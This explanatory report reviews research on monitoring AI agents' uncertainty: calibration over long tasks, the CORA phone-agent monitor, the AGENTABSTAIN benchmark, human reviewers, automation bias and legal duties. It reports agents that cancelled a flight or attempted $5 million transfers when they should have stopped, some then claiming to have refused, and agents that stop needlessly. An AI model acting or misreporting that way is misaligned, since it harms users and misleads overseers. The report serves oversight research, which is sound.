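An obvious way to score a whole task is to multiply the agent's confidence in each step. Suppose a task has 20 steps, the agent gets each one right 95% of the time and always states 95% confidence, and a single wrong step ruins the task. The agent is perfectly calibrated at every step, but its success rate on the whole task depends on how the errors are distributed:

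- If the errors are independent, all 20 steps succeed in 0.95²⁰, or 36%, of runs.
- If the errors share one cause, such as a misread instruction that spoils every step, they all fall in the same 5% of runs and the other 95% succeed.
- If each step fails in a different 5% of runs, every run contains one error, because 20 × 5% is 100%, and no run succeeds.

Multiplication gives the right total only if each factor is the chance that a step succeeds given that all earlier steps succeeded. When all errors share one cause, that chance is 95% for the first step and 100% for the other 19. Lin and colleagues derive how far it differs from the step's overall success rate, p:

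difference = ρ × √(p(1 − p)) × √((1 − R)/R),

where R is the chance that all earlier steps succeeded and ρ is the correlation between that event and success at the current step. With p = 0.95 and a modest ρ of 0.2, the chance rises from 95% to 96.5% when R is 0.9, and to 99.4% when R is 0.5. Dependence therefore matters more as a task gets longer and fewer runs remain free of errors.

In ALFWorld, a simulation of household tasks, multiplying the success rates of individual steps underestimated how often Qwen3.5 9B would take many right steps in a row. A step counted as right if it did not take the agent further from its goal. Multiplication gave a 49% chance of 20 right steps in a row, but the actual figure was 62%. For 50 steps, it gave 14%, and the actual figure was 27%.

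Overconfidence makes the product of the step confidences too high. If an agent states 95% confidence in steps that it gets right 80% of the time, the product for four independent steps is 81%, while the true chance of getting all four right is 41%. Lin and colleagues also tested chains of four separate questions. In the one condition where errors were measurably correlated, overconfidence distorted the product about ten times as much as the correlation did.

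The calculation also assumes that the agent never repairs a mistake. An agent may notice a failed search and try again, so a task can succeed even when a step fails. An operator therefore needs a direct estimate of whether the whole task will succeed and has to check that estimate against actual outcomes.

### Checking confidence along the way

Lin and colleagues tested such estimates by asking agents at every step, which they call a checkpoint, how likely the whole task was to succeed, then comparing each forecast with the final outcome. Two models answered questions by looking up articles, in at most six steps, and two did household tasks in ALFWorld, in at most 50. In the table, the gap is the average stated chance of success minus the actual success rate, in percentage points, so a positive gap means overconfidence.

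| Model and task | Tasks completed | Gap early in the run | Gap late in the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B, questions | 66% | −9.6 | +28.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, questions | 72% | +24.5 | +60.8 |
| Qwen3.5 9B, household | 51% | −11.7 | +42.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, household | 32% | +30.1 | +83.2 |

All four models were overconfident late in the run, partly because runs that last that long are mostly going badly and the agents did not lower their forecasts enough to reflect this. On the questions, Qwen2.5 succeeded in 77% of the runs that ended after three steps, but in only 13% of those that reached the six-step limit.

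Averaging over all checkpoints hides this pattern. Qwen2.5's forecasts were 17 points too low at the first step and 32 points too high at the sixth, but its overall calibration error was 12.5 points. Recalibrating the forecasts on all checkpoints together reduced that error to 2.8 points but left the gaps at late steps almost unchanged. An operator who saw only the improved average would expect the forecasts to be reliable at those late steps, where monitoring most depends on them.

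The researchers also compared the forecasts with a baseline that used only the step number. On the household tasks, the step number separated successful runs from failed ones with an AUROC of 0.76 for Qwen3.5 and 0.77 for Llama, while the models' stated confidence reached only 0.53 and 0.29. Llama's AUROC was below 0.5 because its forecasts tended to be higher in runs that failed. On the questions, Qwen2.5's confidence did slightly better than the step number (0.59 against 0.56), but the difference could be due to chance. Gemini's confidence ranked runs better than the step number did, though its probabilities were much less accurate.

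For the two household agents, sending every run to a person after a set number of steps would probably work better than monitoring stated confidence, and it takes almost no computation. However, these are small models. Gemini, the strongest of the four, did only the short tasks, which took it 2.7 steps on average, and its late gap is based on just 13 checkpoints. These experiments did not test how well a leading model forecasts its own success over 50 steps.

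The household runs also show how early a warning has to come. In runs with an error, Qwen3.5 made its first error about 35% of the way through and Llama about 20%. Both models stated about 85% confidence in their action at that step. In roughly six of ten such runs, the agent later got back to being as close to the goal as it was before the error. Yet it completed the task in only 10% of the runs for Qwen3.5 and 8% for Llama. Lin and colleagues blame the low completion rate on the steps the agent spent undoing the damage. Harder tasks probably also cause more errors, which would explain part of the low rate.

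### Whether stepping in would help

Even an accurate forecast of failure doesn't tell an operator whether to interrupt. Lin and colleagues argue that monitors should estimate the intervention advantage, a measure that other researchers proposed in 2026. For an intervention i at a given point in the task, it is

A = E[U | do i] − E[U | continue],

where U is the value of the final result and E is the expected value given everything that has happened so far. The operator should intervene if A is greater than the cost of intervening.

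Suppose a successful task is worth 100 points, a harmless failure 0, and a question to the user costs 2. The agent could be in any of these situations:

| Situation | Chance of failure | Value of continuing | Value of asking, after its cost | Net gain from asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure which report to summarise | 40% | 60 | 93 | +33 |
| Email already sent, perhaps to the wrong person | 40% | 60 | 58 | −2 |
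| About to delete files, perhaps the wrong ones | 10% | −10 | 88 | +98 |

In the first situation, the user's reply raises the chance of success to 95%. In the second, the reply comes too late to change anything. In the third, deleting the wrong files would carry a penalty of 1,000 points, and the user would catch the mistake. A monitor that interrupts when the risk exceeds 20% would ask a useless question about the email and let the agent delete the files.

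Chow's rule withholds an answer when its chance of being wrong is too high. It is a special case that assumes withholding is the only alternative and always carries the same penalty, so a higher risk always makes withholding more attractive. During a long task, an intervention can become less useful even if the risk stays the same, because the agent has already taken the step that mattered.

The advantage is hard to estimate in practice because an operator sees only one of the two outcomes. If a person stops the agent, nobody learns how the task would have ended. In a simulation, a developer could save the state, run the task with and without the intervention, and compare the results. A live system would need something like a controlled trial. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that neither the methods for estimating the advantage nor the benchmarks for testing those methods are standardised.

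### Limiting harmful actions on a phone

*CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor for agents that operate phone apps, where a single tap can send money or share private photos. Before the agent acts, a model called the Guardian estimates the risk of the proposed action from the user's goal, the screen and the recent steps. Low-risk actions go ahead. A second model, the Diagnostician, examines each of the others, then aborts it, asks the user to confirm it or tells the agent to reconsider. Both models treat the user's original instruction as fixed and all text on the screen as untrusted, so that a malicious pop-up is less likely to redirect the agent.

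The threshold is set by conformal risk control. The corrected rate is (k + 1)/(n + 1), as for false alarms, but here n is the number of graded actions and k is the number of harmful ones that the threshold would let through. The system uses the highest threshold that keeps this rate within the harm limit. With 1,075 graded actions and a limit of 5%, k can be at most 52.

This formula limits harmful executed actions as a share of all proposed actions. If the agent executes only half of its proposed actions, a 1% limit allows 2% of the executed ones to be harmful, so Feng and colleagues overstate the guarantee when they write that this limit keeps the harmful share of autonomous actions to 1%. The limit also applies to individual actions, not whole tasks. In tasks of 20 proposed actions, a 1% limit allows an average of 0.2 harmful actions per task, so up to one task in five could contain one.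 A 5% limit allows an average of one per task.

The main test used 150 tasks in which the user requested something harmful, the screen showed a message meant to mislead the agent, or the agent could easily make a damaging mistake. With CORA, the agent executed 79.8% of proposed actions, and 4.4% of all proposed actions were both harmful and executed. For AutoGLM, an unguarded phone agent, these figures were 44.4% and 3.6%. CORA therefore allowed a much larger share of actions but did not reduce total harm. The study calls the share of executed actions the "Goal Achievement Rate", although this share does not measure whether the agent completed any task.

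The harm figures are also inconsistent. By the study's definitions, the harm rate among executed actions can't be lower than the rate among all proposed actions, but it is lower for three of the eight systems. The comparison between systems is therefore uncertain.

CORA's rate of false alarms varied widely between tests. On 150 harmless tasks, it sent only 0.4% of actions to the Diagnostician. On MobileRisk, a separate benchmark, it caught 76% of the unsafe cases but flagged 54% of the safe ones. The agent completed 8 of 20 ordinary phone tasks with CORA and 6 without it, a difference too small to show that the monitor helped.

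In one experiment with a 5% limit on the harm rate, the agent executed 90.0% of actions when only those below the threshold went ahead, and the harm rate was 2.4%. With the Diagnostician's decisions included, it executed 93.3% and the harm rate was 5.7%, above the limit. The Diagnostician probably released some actions that the Guardian had rejected. If so, nearly all of the released actions were harmful, since both figures rose by about 3.3 points. The formula's guarantee covers only the threshold, so an operator who adds a second decision after it has to calibrate the two together.

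The guarantee also assumes exchangeability, but actions within a task are not exchangeable, because each tap determines the next screen. Feng and colleagues keep all the steps of a task in the same part of the data, which keeps near-copies of test material out of the calibration set but does not make the steps exchangeable. They also wrote the 150 harmful tasks separately from the calibration data, so the guarantee does not cover the results on those tasks. They judge harm one step at a time, which could miss a series of individually harmless steps that together expose private data.

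### Needless stopping and failure to stop

An agent that stops too often is as easy to build as one that never stops, so a useful test has to measure both faults in the same agent. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this with 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated environments. The two tasks in a pair differ in one detail. In one pair, the user wants a briefing based on the approved 2024 version of a policy document. In one task, the records confirm that the 2024 version is approved, and the agent should write the briefing. In the other, a registry lists the 2025 version as the approved one, and the agent should refuse or ask.

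An agent gets credit for a pair only if it handles both versions correctly. Always acting and always refusing both score 0%, and choosing at random scores at most 25%. The researchers tested 17 models:

| Model | Acted when it should | Stopped when it should | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 65.4% | 59.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 79.0% | 59.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.7% | 43.6% | 39.7% |
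| Average of 17 models | 80.6% | 59.1% | 45.7% |

The top two models are practically tied, but an operator would need to treat them differently. Gemini 3.1 Pro more often goes ahead when it should stop, so a monitor that intervenes has more errors to catch than it would with Claude Opus 4.7. With Opus, the operator would gain more by helping the agent finish legitimate tasks. Some failures to act may come from a lack of skill rather than needless caution.

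Skill at completing tasks barely predicted skill at stopping correctly. If the two were unrelated, the averages in the table would give a combined score of about 48%, close to the actual 45.7%. The agents were also no more careful in tasks that involved changes, such as deleting a file. They stopped correctly in 58.5% of those tasks, compared with 61.8% of tasks that asked only for information.

In 74% of failures where the problem appeared only during the task, the agent had already received a warning sign from a tool and carried on. A monitor that reads tool results could look for these warning signs even when the agent's confidence stays high.

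The monitor should also read the agent's actions, not just its final message. In 2.6% of the runs where the agent should have stopped, it acted first and then told the user that it had refused or needed clarification. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the user's rebooking instructions contradicted each other. From the final message alone, such a run would look like a correct abstention.

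Liu and colleagues ran each task once. The models date from May 2026 or earlier, so newer ones may do better. The study tested the agents' own decisions, without an uncertainty monitor, so the results show how much those decisions could improve but not how much of that improvement a monitor would produce.

### Stopping, asking and narrowing permissions

An agent can stop most safely before its first action that cannot be undone. If an agent changing a traveller's flight stops after cancelling the old ticket but before booking a new one, the traveller is left without a ticket. A monitor for this task should therefore run its strictest check just before the cancellation. After that, finding another seat may be better than stopping, even if the agent is less certain than before.

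Asking the user keeps the task going, but it helps only if they know the answer. A traveller can say which of two airports they meant, but probably not whether the airline's database is out of date. Lin and colleagues describe a method that chooses the question whose answer should remove the most uncertainty about what the user wants, and asks it only if the gain outweighs the disruption to the user. If two airports are equally likely, a clear reply removes 0.69 nats of entropy. If the agent is 90% sure that the traveller wants an aisle seat, a reply removes only 0.33 nats on average. Entropy doesn't measure consequences, so the operator still has to give a wrong airport more weight than a wrong seat.

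KnowNo, an earlier method that Lin and colleagues also describe, uses a statistical guarantee to decide when a robot should ask for help. It keeps every next action that scores above a calibrated threshold. If one action remains, the robot carries it out, and if several remain, it asks. The guarantee covers how often the remaining actions include the right one, and like CORA's, it assumes exchangeability.

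Narrowing permissions means preventing the agent from taking some actions on its own, either from the start or when the risk rises. An operator might let an agent search for flights and hold seats but require approval to cancel or pay. This works even when the agent is confidently wrong, because the rule does not depend on its confidence. However, requiring approval also delays every correct payment.

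Permissions and uncertainty scores can complement each other. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 payments, 20 of them wrong, and an uncertainty monitor flags 12 of the wrong ones and 50 of the right ones. The user is asked about 62 payments instead of all 1,000, but even if they catch every flagged error, 8 wrong payments go through. If the operator also caps each payment at £500, those 8 errors can cost at most £4,000.

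In Liu and colleagues' tests, three agents tried to transfer $5 million when they should have stopped. The transfers failed only because the simulated account held too little money. A spending cap would have blocked the transfers even if the account had held enough, no matter how certain the agents were.

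## Reviewers, users and legal duties

Sending a doubtful payment or answer to a person helps only if that person checks it well. Whether flagging cases based on an uncertainty score prevents more harm than it causes therefore depends on the people who read the flags. The first difficulty is the number of flags.

Suppose a system gives 10,000 answers a day and 4% of them are wrong. Its monitor flags 80% of the wrong answers and 10% of the correct ones.

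| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 320 | 80 | 400 |
| Right answers | 960 | 8,640 | 9,600 |
| Total | 1,280 | 8,720 | 10,000 |

Only a quarter of the 1,280 flags point to an error, even though the monitor is good. If its scores for correct and incorrect outputs follow bell curves of equal width, its AUROC is about 0.93, which is higher than even good uncertainty scores usually reach on trivia questions.

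At three minutes per flag, the reviews take 64 hours, or a full day's work for eight people. If the reviewers correct 80% of the flagged errors and wrongly change 5% of the flagged answers that were right, they fix 256 errors and introduce 48 new ones. Users then receive 192 wrong answers instead of 400.

A more accurate model barely reduces this workload. If 1% of the answers are wrong and the monitor's catch and false-alarm rates stay the same, the monitor still raises 1,070 flags a day, and only 80 of them (7.5%) point to an error. The operator would have to raise the threshold to keep the flags worth reviewing.

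### Alarm fatigue

People who receive many alarms, most of them false, tend to respond less carefully to all of them. This is called alarm fatigue, and most of the evidence on it comes from hospitals, where software warns staff about drug doses and interactions. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a review of such software, explains the fatigue as a shift from analysing each alert to reacting out of habit. In one study it describes, nurses in British hospitals who received more than 20 alerts per shift reported less vigilance and overrode more alerts than those who received fewer than 10. The study relied partly on the nurses' own reports, collected at a single point in time, so it cannot establish that the alerts caused the difference.

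Each of the eight reviewers in the example would handle 160 flags a day. The comparison with nurses is loose because alerts interrupt a nurse's other work, while checking flags is a reviewer's whole job.

Counting dismissed flags is a poor way to measure fatigue. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* points out that staff may override an alert because it is a duplicate or because they have a good reason to make an exception. Even a perfect reviewer would dismiss 75% of the flags in the example. An operator could learn more by mixing answers with known errors into the queue and counting how many reviewers catch.

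If fatigue is severe, a monitor that catches fewer errors can prevent more harm. Suppose a stricter threshold for flagging catches only half of the 400 errors but raises false alarms on just 2% of the right answers, and reviewers with fewer flags check each one more carefully:

| | Flags | Errors flagged | Share of these that reviewers fix | Errors fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original threshold | 1,280 | 320 | 50% | 160 |
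| Stricter threshold | 392 | 200 | 90% | 180 |

The shares that reviewers fix are invented, and an operator would have to measure them.

*Making Healthcare Safer IV*, an American review of patient-safety research, found that electronic prescribing systems with medication alerts were associated with fewer medication errors, even though staff overrode many of the alerts. Improved or better-targeted alerts were also associated with fewer errors. These alerts mostly concern known dangers, such as drug interactions, so the results may not apply to a score that only estimates the chance of a mistake.

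Hospitals have tried ranking alerts by severity, requiring a written reason for overriding the most serious ones, and using software that learns which alerts each prescriber ignores and stops showing them. The last method is risky for an uncertainty monitor because if tired reviewers dismiss correct flags, the software will learn to hide them.

### Trusting answers that have no flag

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation despite evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but twelve of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists gave the right rating for about 80% of mammograms when the suggestion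 was correct, but only 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

Training does not remove automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* studied 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on using AI. Each diagnosed six written cases and could choose whether to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations. That group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the group with error-free advice. This comparison does not show how either group would have done without AI.

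A monitor can strengthen automation bias by making unflagged answers look approved. In the example, about 1 in 109 unflagged answers is wrong (80 of 8,720), compared with 1 in 25 answers before the monitor was added. A user who checks a hundred unflagged answers will probably find one error or none, and may reasonably stop checking.

If users stop checking for errors because they rely on a monitor, this can cancel the monitor's benefit. Suppose that without a monitor, users notice half of 400 errors, and the other 200 do harm. With the monitor, users stop checking and leave the errors to reviewers. The monitor flags 320 errors and the reviewers fix half of them, so the other 160 and the 80 unflagged errors do harm, 240 in total. If the reviewers fix 80% of the flagged errors instead, only 144 errors do harm, and the monitor is still worth having.

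For *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight AI users about possible confidence labels. One took a high-confidence label to mean that the system had already verified the answer, and concluded "I wouldn't need to do that". Others understood a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, the share of the answer that was right, or how closely the answer followed its source. Several switched between these meanings during the interview.

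### What people do with displayed confidence

Warren and colleagues also ran an experiment in June 2025 with 5,151 American adults who used AI. Each participant saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about a houseplant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Some answers were wrong, and the wrong medical answer gave a starting dose five times too high. Most participants also saw a sign of high or low confidence, which appeared equally often with right and wrong answers.

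Participants rated the accuracy of the answers at 3.77 out of 5 when the sign showed high confidence and 3.62 when it showed low confidence. They also rated right answers at 3.77 and wrong ones at 3.62, so a warning and an actual error each lowered ratings by only 0.15 points. The form of the sign made little difference. But participants were judging answers to someone else's question, and a warning might have more effect on people about to take the drug.

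Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested decisions. Their 192 participants, none of whom worked in medicine, answered eight difficult medical questions with the help of responses from GPT-4o mini, half of which were wrong. They could follow links or search the web before deciding. The researchers divided them into four groups of 48:

| What participants saw | Right decisions | Agreed with the AI | Clicked a link |
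|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 65.7% | 67.4% | 55.7% |
| One score for the whole answer | 61.7% | 65.7% | no significant change |
| A score for each reasoning step | 64.6% | 66.9% | 31.8% |
| Uncertain words in red | 64.8% | 73.0% | no significant change |

None of the displays improved decisions. Highlighting uncertain words made people agree with the AI more often, and scoring each reasoning step led them to click fewer links to outside sources. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the step-by-step display may have seemed clear enough for people to judge the answer without looking elsewhere. The size of the drop is doubtful, because the overall average reported for this group is higher than its rates for both right and wrong answers.

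The study was too small to rule out a gain of a few percentage points. The scores may also have been poor, since the researchers deliberately did not select them for quality and note that models are often overconfident. The result is therefore evidence against displaying whatever uncertainty a model reports, but weaker evidence against displaying an accurate score.

Even an accurate uncertainty score may not help people who struggle with the same questions as the AI. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) summarises an earlier experiment in which people accepted high-confidence advice more often than low-confidence advice, but made no better decisions, because they also struggled with the cases that the AI was unsure about. In another study it describes, people accepted fewer answers when the wording was hedged, but were no more accurate. To improve on the model's answers,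 a reviewer needs knowledge, time or tools that the model lacked.

Explaining the uncertainty may not help either. In an experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's average confidence in their decisions was 5.78 out of 7, whether they saw an explanation of the AI's uncertainty or no explanation. They were slightly less confident when the AI was less certain, so they had noticed the uncertainty.

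Physicians can also become more trusting when they see where a system is unsure. In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, nine physicians judged an AI's outlines of diseased areas on spinal scans. When uncertainty was displayed, their trust rose from 3.2 to 3.8 out of 5 and their average review time fell from 45 to 39 seconds. These measurements alone don't show whether the display directed their attention to the doubtful areas, which would be an improvement, or made them less careful elsewhere, which would be a danger.

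### When people learn to use a score

People can learn to correct a misleading confidence figure if they find out whether the answers were right. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, showed 200 people an AI's confidence in its judgment of which colour of dots was most common. In each of 50 rounds, participants guessed whether the AI was right and then learned whether they had guessed correctly. The dots gave no clue, because the colours were equally common.

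| The AI's confidence | Right guesses, first 10 rounds | Right guesses, last 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed, so that low meant right | 42% | 69% |

Participants adjusted to confidence that was consistently too high or too low, which suggests that perfect calibration matters less for experienced users. The reversed score was harder to adjust to, and 44% of the people who saw it did not learn to use it well. Some real scores are reversed, such as the disagreement measure that gave bad recommendations from Qwen3 safer scores than good ones.

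However, the task was much easier than reviewing real answers. Someone who knew the pattern could have judged the AI correctly 97% of the time, and the score's AUROC was above 0.99. In real systems, the scores of right and wrong answers overlap far more. Reviewers also seldom find out within seconds whether an answer was right, and they learn nothing about errors that they and the monitor both miss. An operator could give reviewers similar practice with past cases whose right answers are known.

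The best evidence that a warning can help comes from a randomised trial. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 AI-trained physicians six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and planted serious errors in three of the recommendations. One group also saw ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy and, for each recommendation, a traffic light and an accuracy rating averaged from three models of different families. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

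The physicians saw the benchmark accuracy and the traffic light together, so either could have produced the gain. Half of the recommendations were wrong, so a warning was far more likely to be right than it would be in a system with a 4% error rate. The trial supports using warnings from other models in a short task, but it does not show whether physicians would still pay attention to them after hundreds of false alarms.

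### When the system tells a doctor that it has no answer

Withholding an answer avoids automation bias, but people can misinterpret the lack of an answer. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested this in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) with 259 American clinicians who treat patients with acute respiratory failure. The condition has three common causes (pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease), each with its own treatment, and a patient may have several at once.

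Each clinician first treated three patients without AI and then six with it. An older kind of AI model, trained on X-rays and patient data, gave a separate score for each cause. One group of 125 clinicians saw every score. For the other 134, the system hid the wrong scores and displayed a message that the model "defers to you". These are the results for the diagnoses that the system would hide:

| | Right treatment decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
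|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| Wrong score shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| Score withheld | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Withholding the wrong scores eliminated the extra unnecessary treatments. But clinicians still missed 42% of needed treatments, compared with 31% without AI. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians may have taken the message to mean that the patient did not have the condition, or focused on the causes that still had a score. All the clinicians had confirmed beforehand that the message expressed no opinion.

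The researchers used the true diagnoses to decide which scores to hide, so an inaccurate uncertainty score did not cause the results. They also hid some correct scores, about 11% of those hidden, to make the system slightly more realistic. A monitor that used an uncertainty score would hide more correct scores and show some wrong ones, so its results could be worse.

The fall in overall accuracy from 62% to 55% was not statistically significant, but the rise in missed treatments was. Among clinicians who had used decision-support software before, missed treatments rose by 2 points, compared with 13 among the others. The study was too small to test that difference, and the experienced group also contained more physicians, but the result suggests that training might help. The clinicians treated cases in an online survey, so their behaviour with real patients may differ.

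Researchers often estimate the accuracy of a system that refers some cases to people by combining the AI's results on the cases it keeps with people's usual results without AI on the rest. In this study, this method would have overestimated people's accuracy on the referred cases.

### Sending uncertain grades to teachers

School grading suits a system that refers uncertain cases to people, because teachers can check a few answers but want software to grade most of them. Li, Filippov and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertain Is the Grade?*, tested 14 uncertainty scores with 14 language models on answers to 14 questions in subjects such as chemistry, earth science and essay writing. Each model graded every answer five times, usually on a scale from 0 to 3.

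The simplest kind of entropy, computed from how often each grade appeared, was the best score on average. A version of semantic entropy, which groups the models' written reasons by meaning, came last on all four measures of how well the scores detected errors. The reasons all discuss the same question and rubric, so their similarity may be a poor sign of whether the grades agree. But the best score varied with the question and the model. In a closer comparison of two models, counting grades worked better for the weaker one, and comparing the reasons worked better for Gemini 3 Flash.

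With five grades on a four-point scale, entropy can take only six values. A class may have 60 answers with the same 4–1 split when the teacher has time to review only 20, and entropy gives no basis for choosing among them. Entropy also ignores the size of the disagreement. Four grades of 3 and one of 2 have an entropy of 0.50 nats, and so do four grades of 3 and one of 0, though the second split could matter much more to the student. An operator could break ties by the distance between the grades.

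Li and colleagues calculated how accurate the remaining grades would be if the software set aside the most uncertain ones. No teachers graded the answers it set aside, so the benchmark cannot show whether referring them to teachers would improve students' final grades. Teachers can also disagree. For the private sets of answers, the researchers needed a third expert whenever the first two gave different grades.

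### Products without published outcomes

Companies already offer tools for sending uncertain answers to human reviewers. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, publishes a design for banks and insurers in *Monitoring LLM Uncertainty in Financial Services on AWS*. The system works much like KnowNo, the method for robots. It delivers an answer if exactly one passes a calibrated threshold and otherwise sends the case to a reviewer. The suggested uses include credit ratings, insurance claims and money-laundering alerts.

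AWS demonstrates the design on multiple-choice exam questions with Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024. The system sent 40% to 41% of ordinary questions to review, and 59% after AWS added a set of difficult ones. AWS had chosen the difficult questions by the model's low confidence, so a measure based on that confidence was almost certain to rise. AWS nevertheless presents the rise as a sign that the system can detect harder questions without knowing the answers.

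The demonstration includes no reviewers, and AWS gives no figures from a bank or insurer on errors prevented, review time or customer complaints. The sepsis tool that hospital staff came to distrust is better documented, but it predicted illness rather than scoring the uncertainty of answers. The evidence for flags therefore comes mostly from short experiments and older medical alerts, but reviewers using a live uncertainty monitor would have to stay attentive for months.

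### What the law requires

AWS tells financial companies that measuring uncertainty is "becoming a regulatory requirement", but none of the rules it cites requires an uncertainty monitor. They call for monitoring, human oversight and knowledge of a model's limits.

The European Union's AI Act sets duties for high-risk systems, which include software that grades students or assesses people's creditworthiness. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse the system's output, and stop the system. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, and providers must state the accuracy and how they measured it in the instructions for use, but neither article requires an uncertainty score for each answer.

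A monitor could help a company meet Article 14 by directing reviewers to doubtful cases, but installing one would not be enough. Article 26 requires the organisation using a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Two reviewers sharing 1,280 flags a day would have 45 seconds for each, which would be hard to defend as effective oversight of credit decisions.

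When the EU adopted the Act in 2024, it set 2 August 2026 as the start of these duties for most high-risk systems and 2 August 2027 for those in products that already need outside safety checks, including many medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. Companies should check the Act's current text for the date that applies to them.

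The financial rules that AWS cites are supervisory guidance. According to AWS's summary, SR 11-7, which the US Federal Reserve issued in 2011, calls for continuing checks on model performance, including whether a model is operating outside the conditions for which the bank validated it. The Bank of England's SS1/23 expects banks to identify their models' limitations and monitor performance with human oversight. SR 11-7 also told banks to understand and account for the uncertainty in their models. A bank could do this with a runtime score, but it could also regularly grade samples of answers or restrict the model to tasks where it has tested well.
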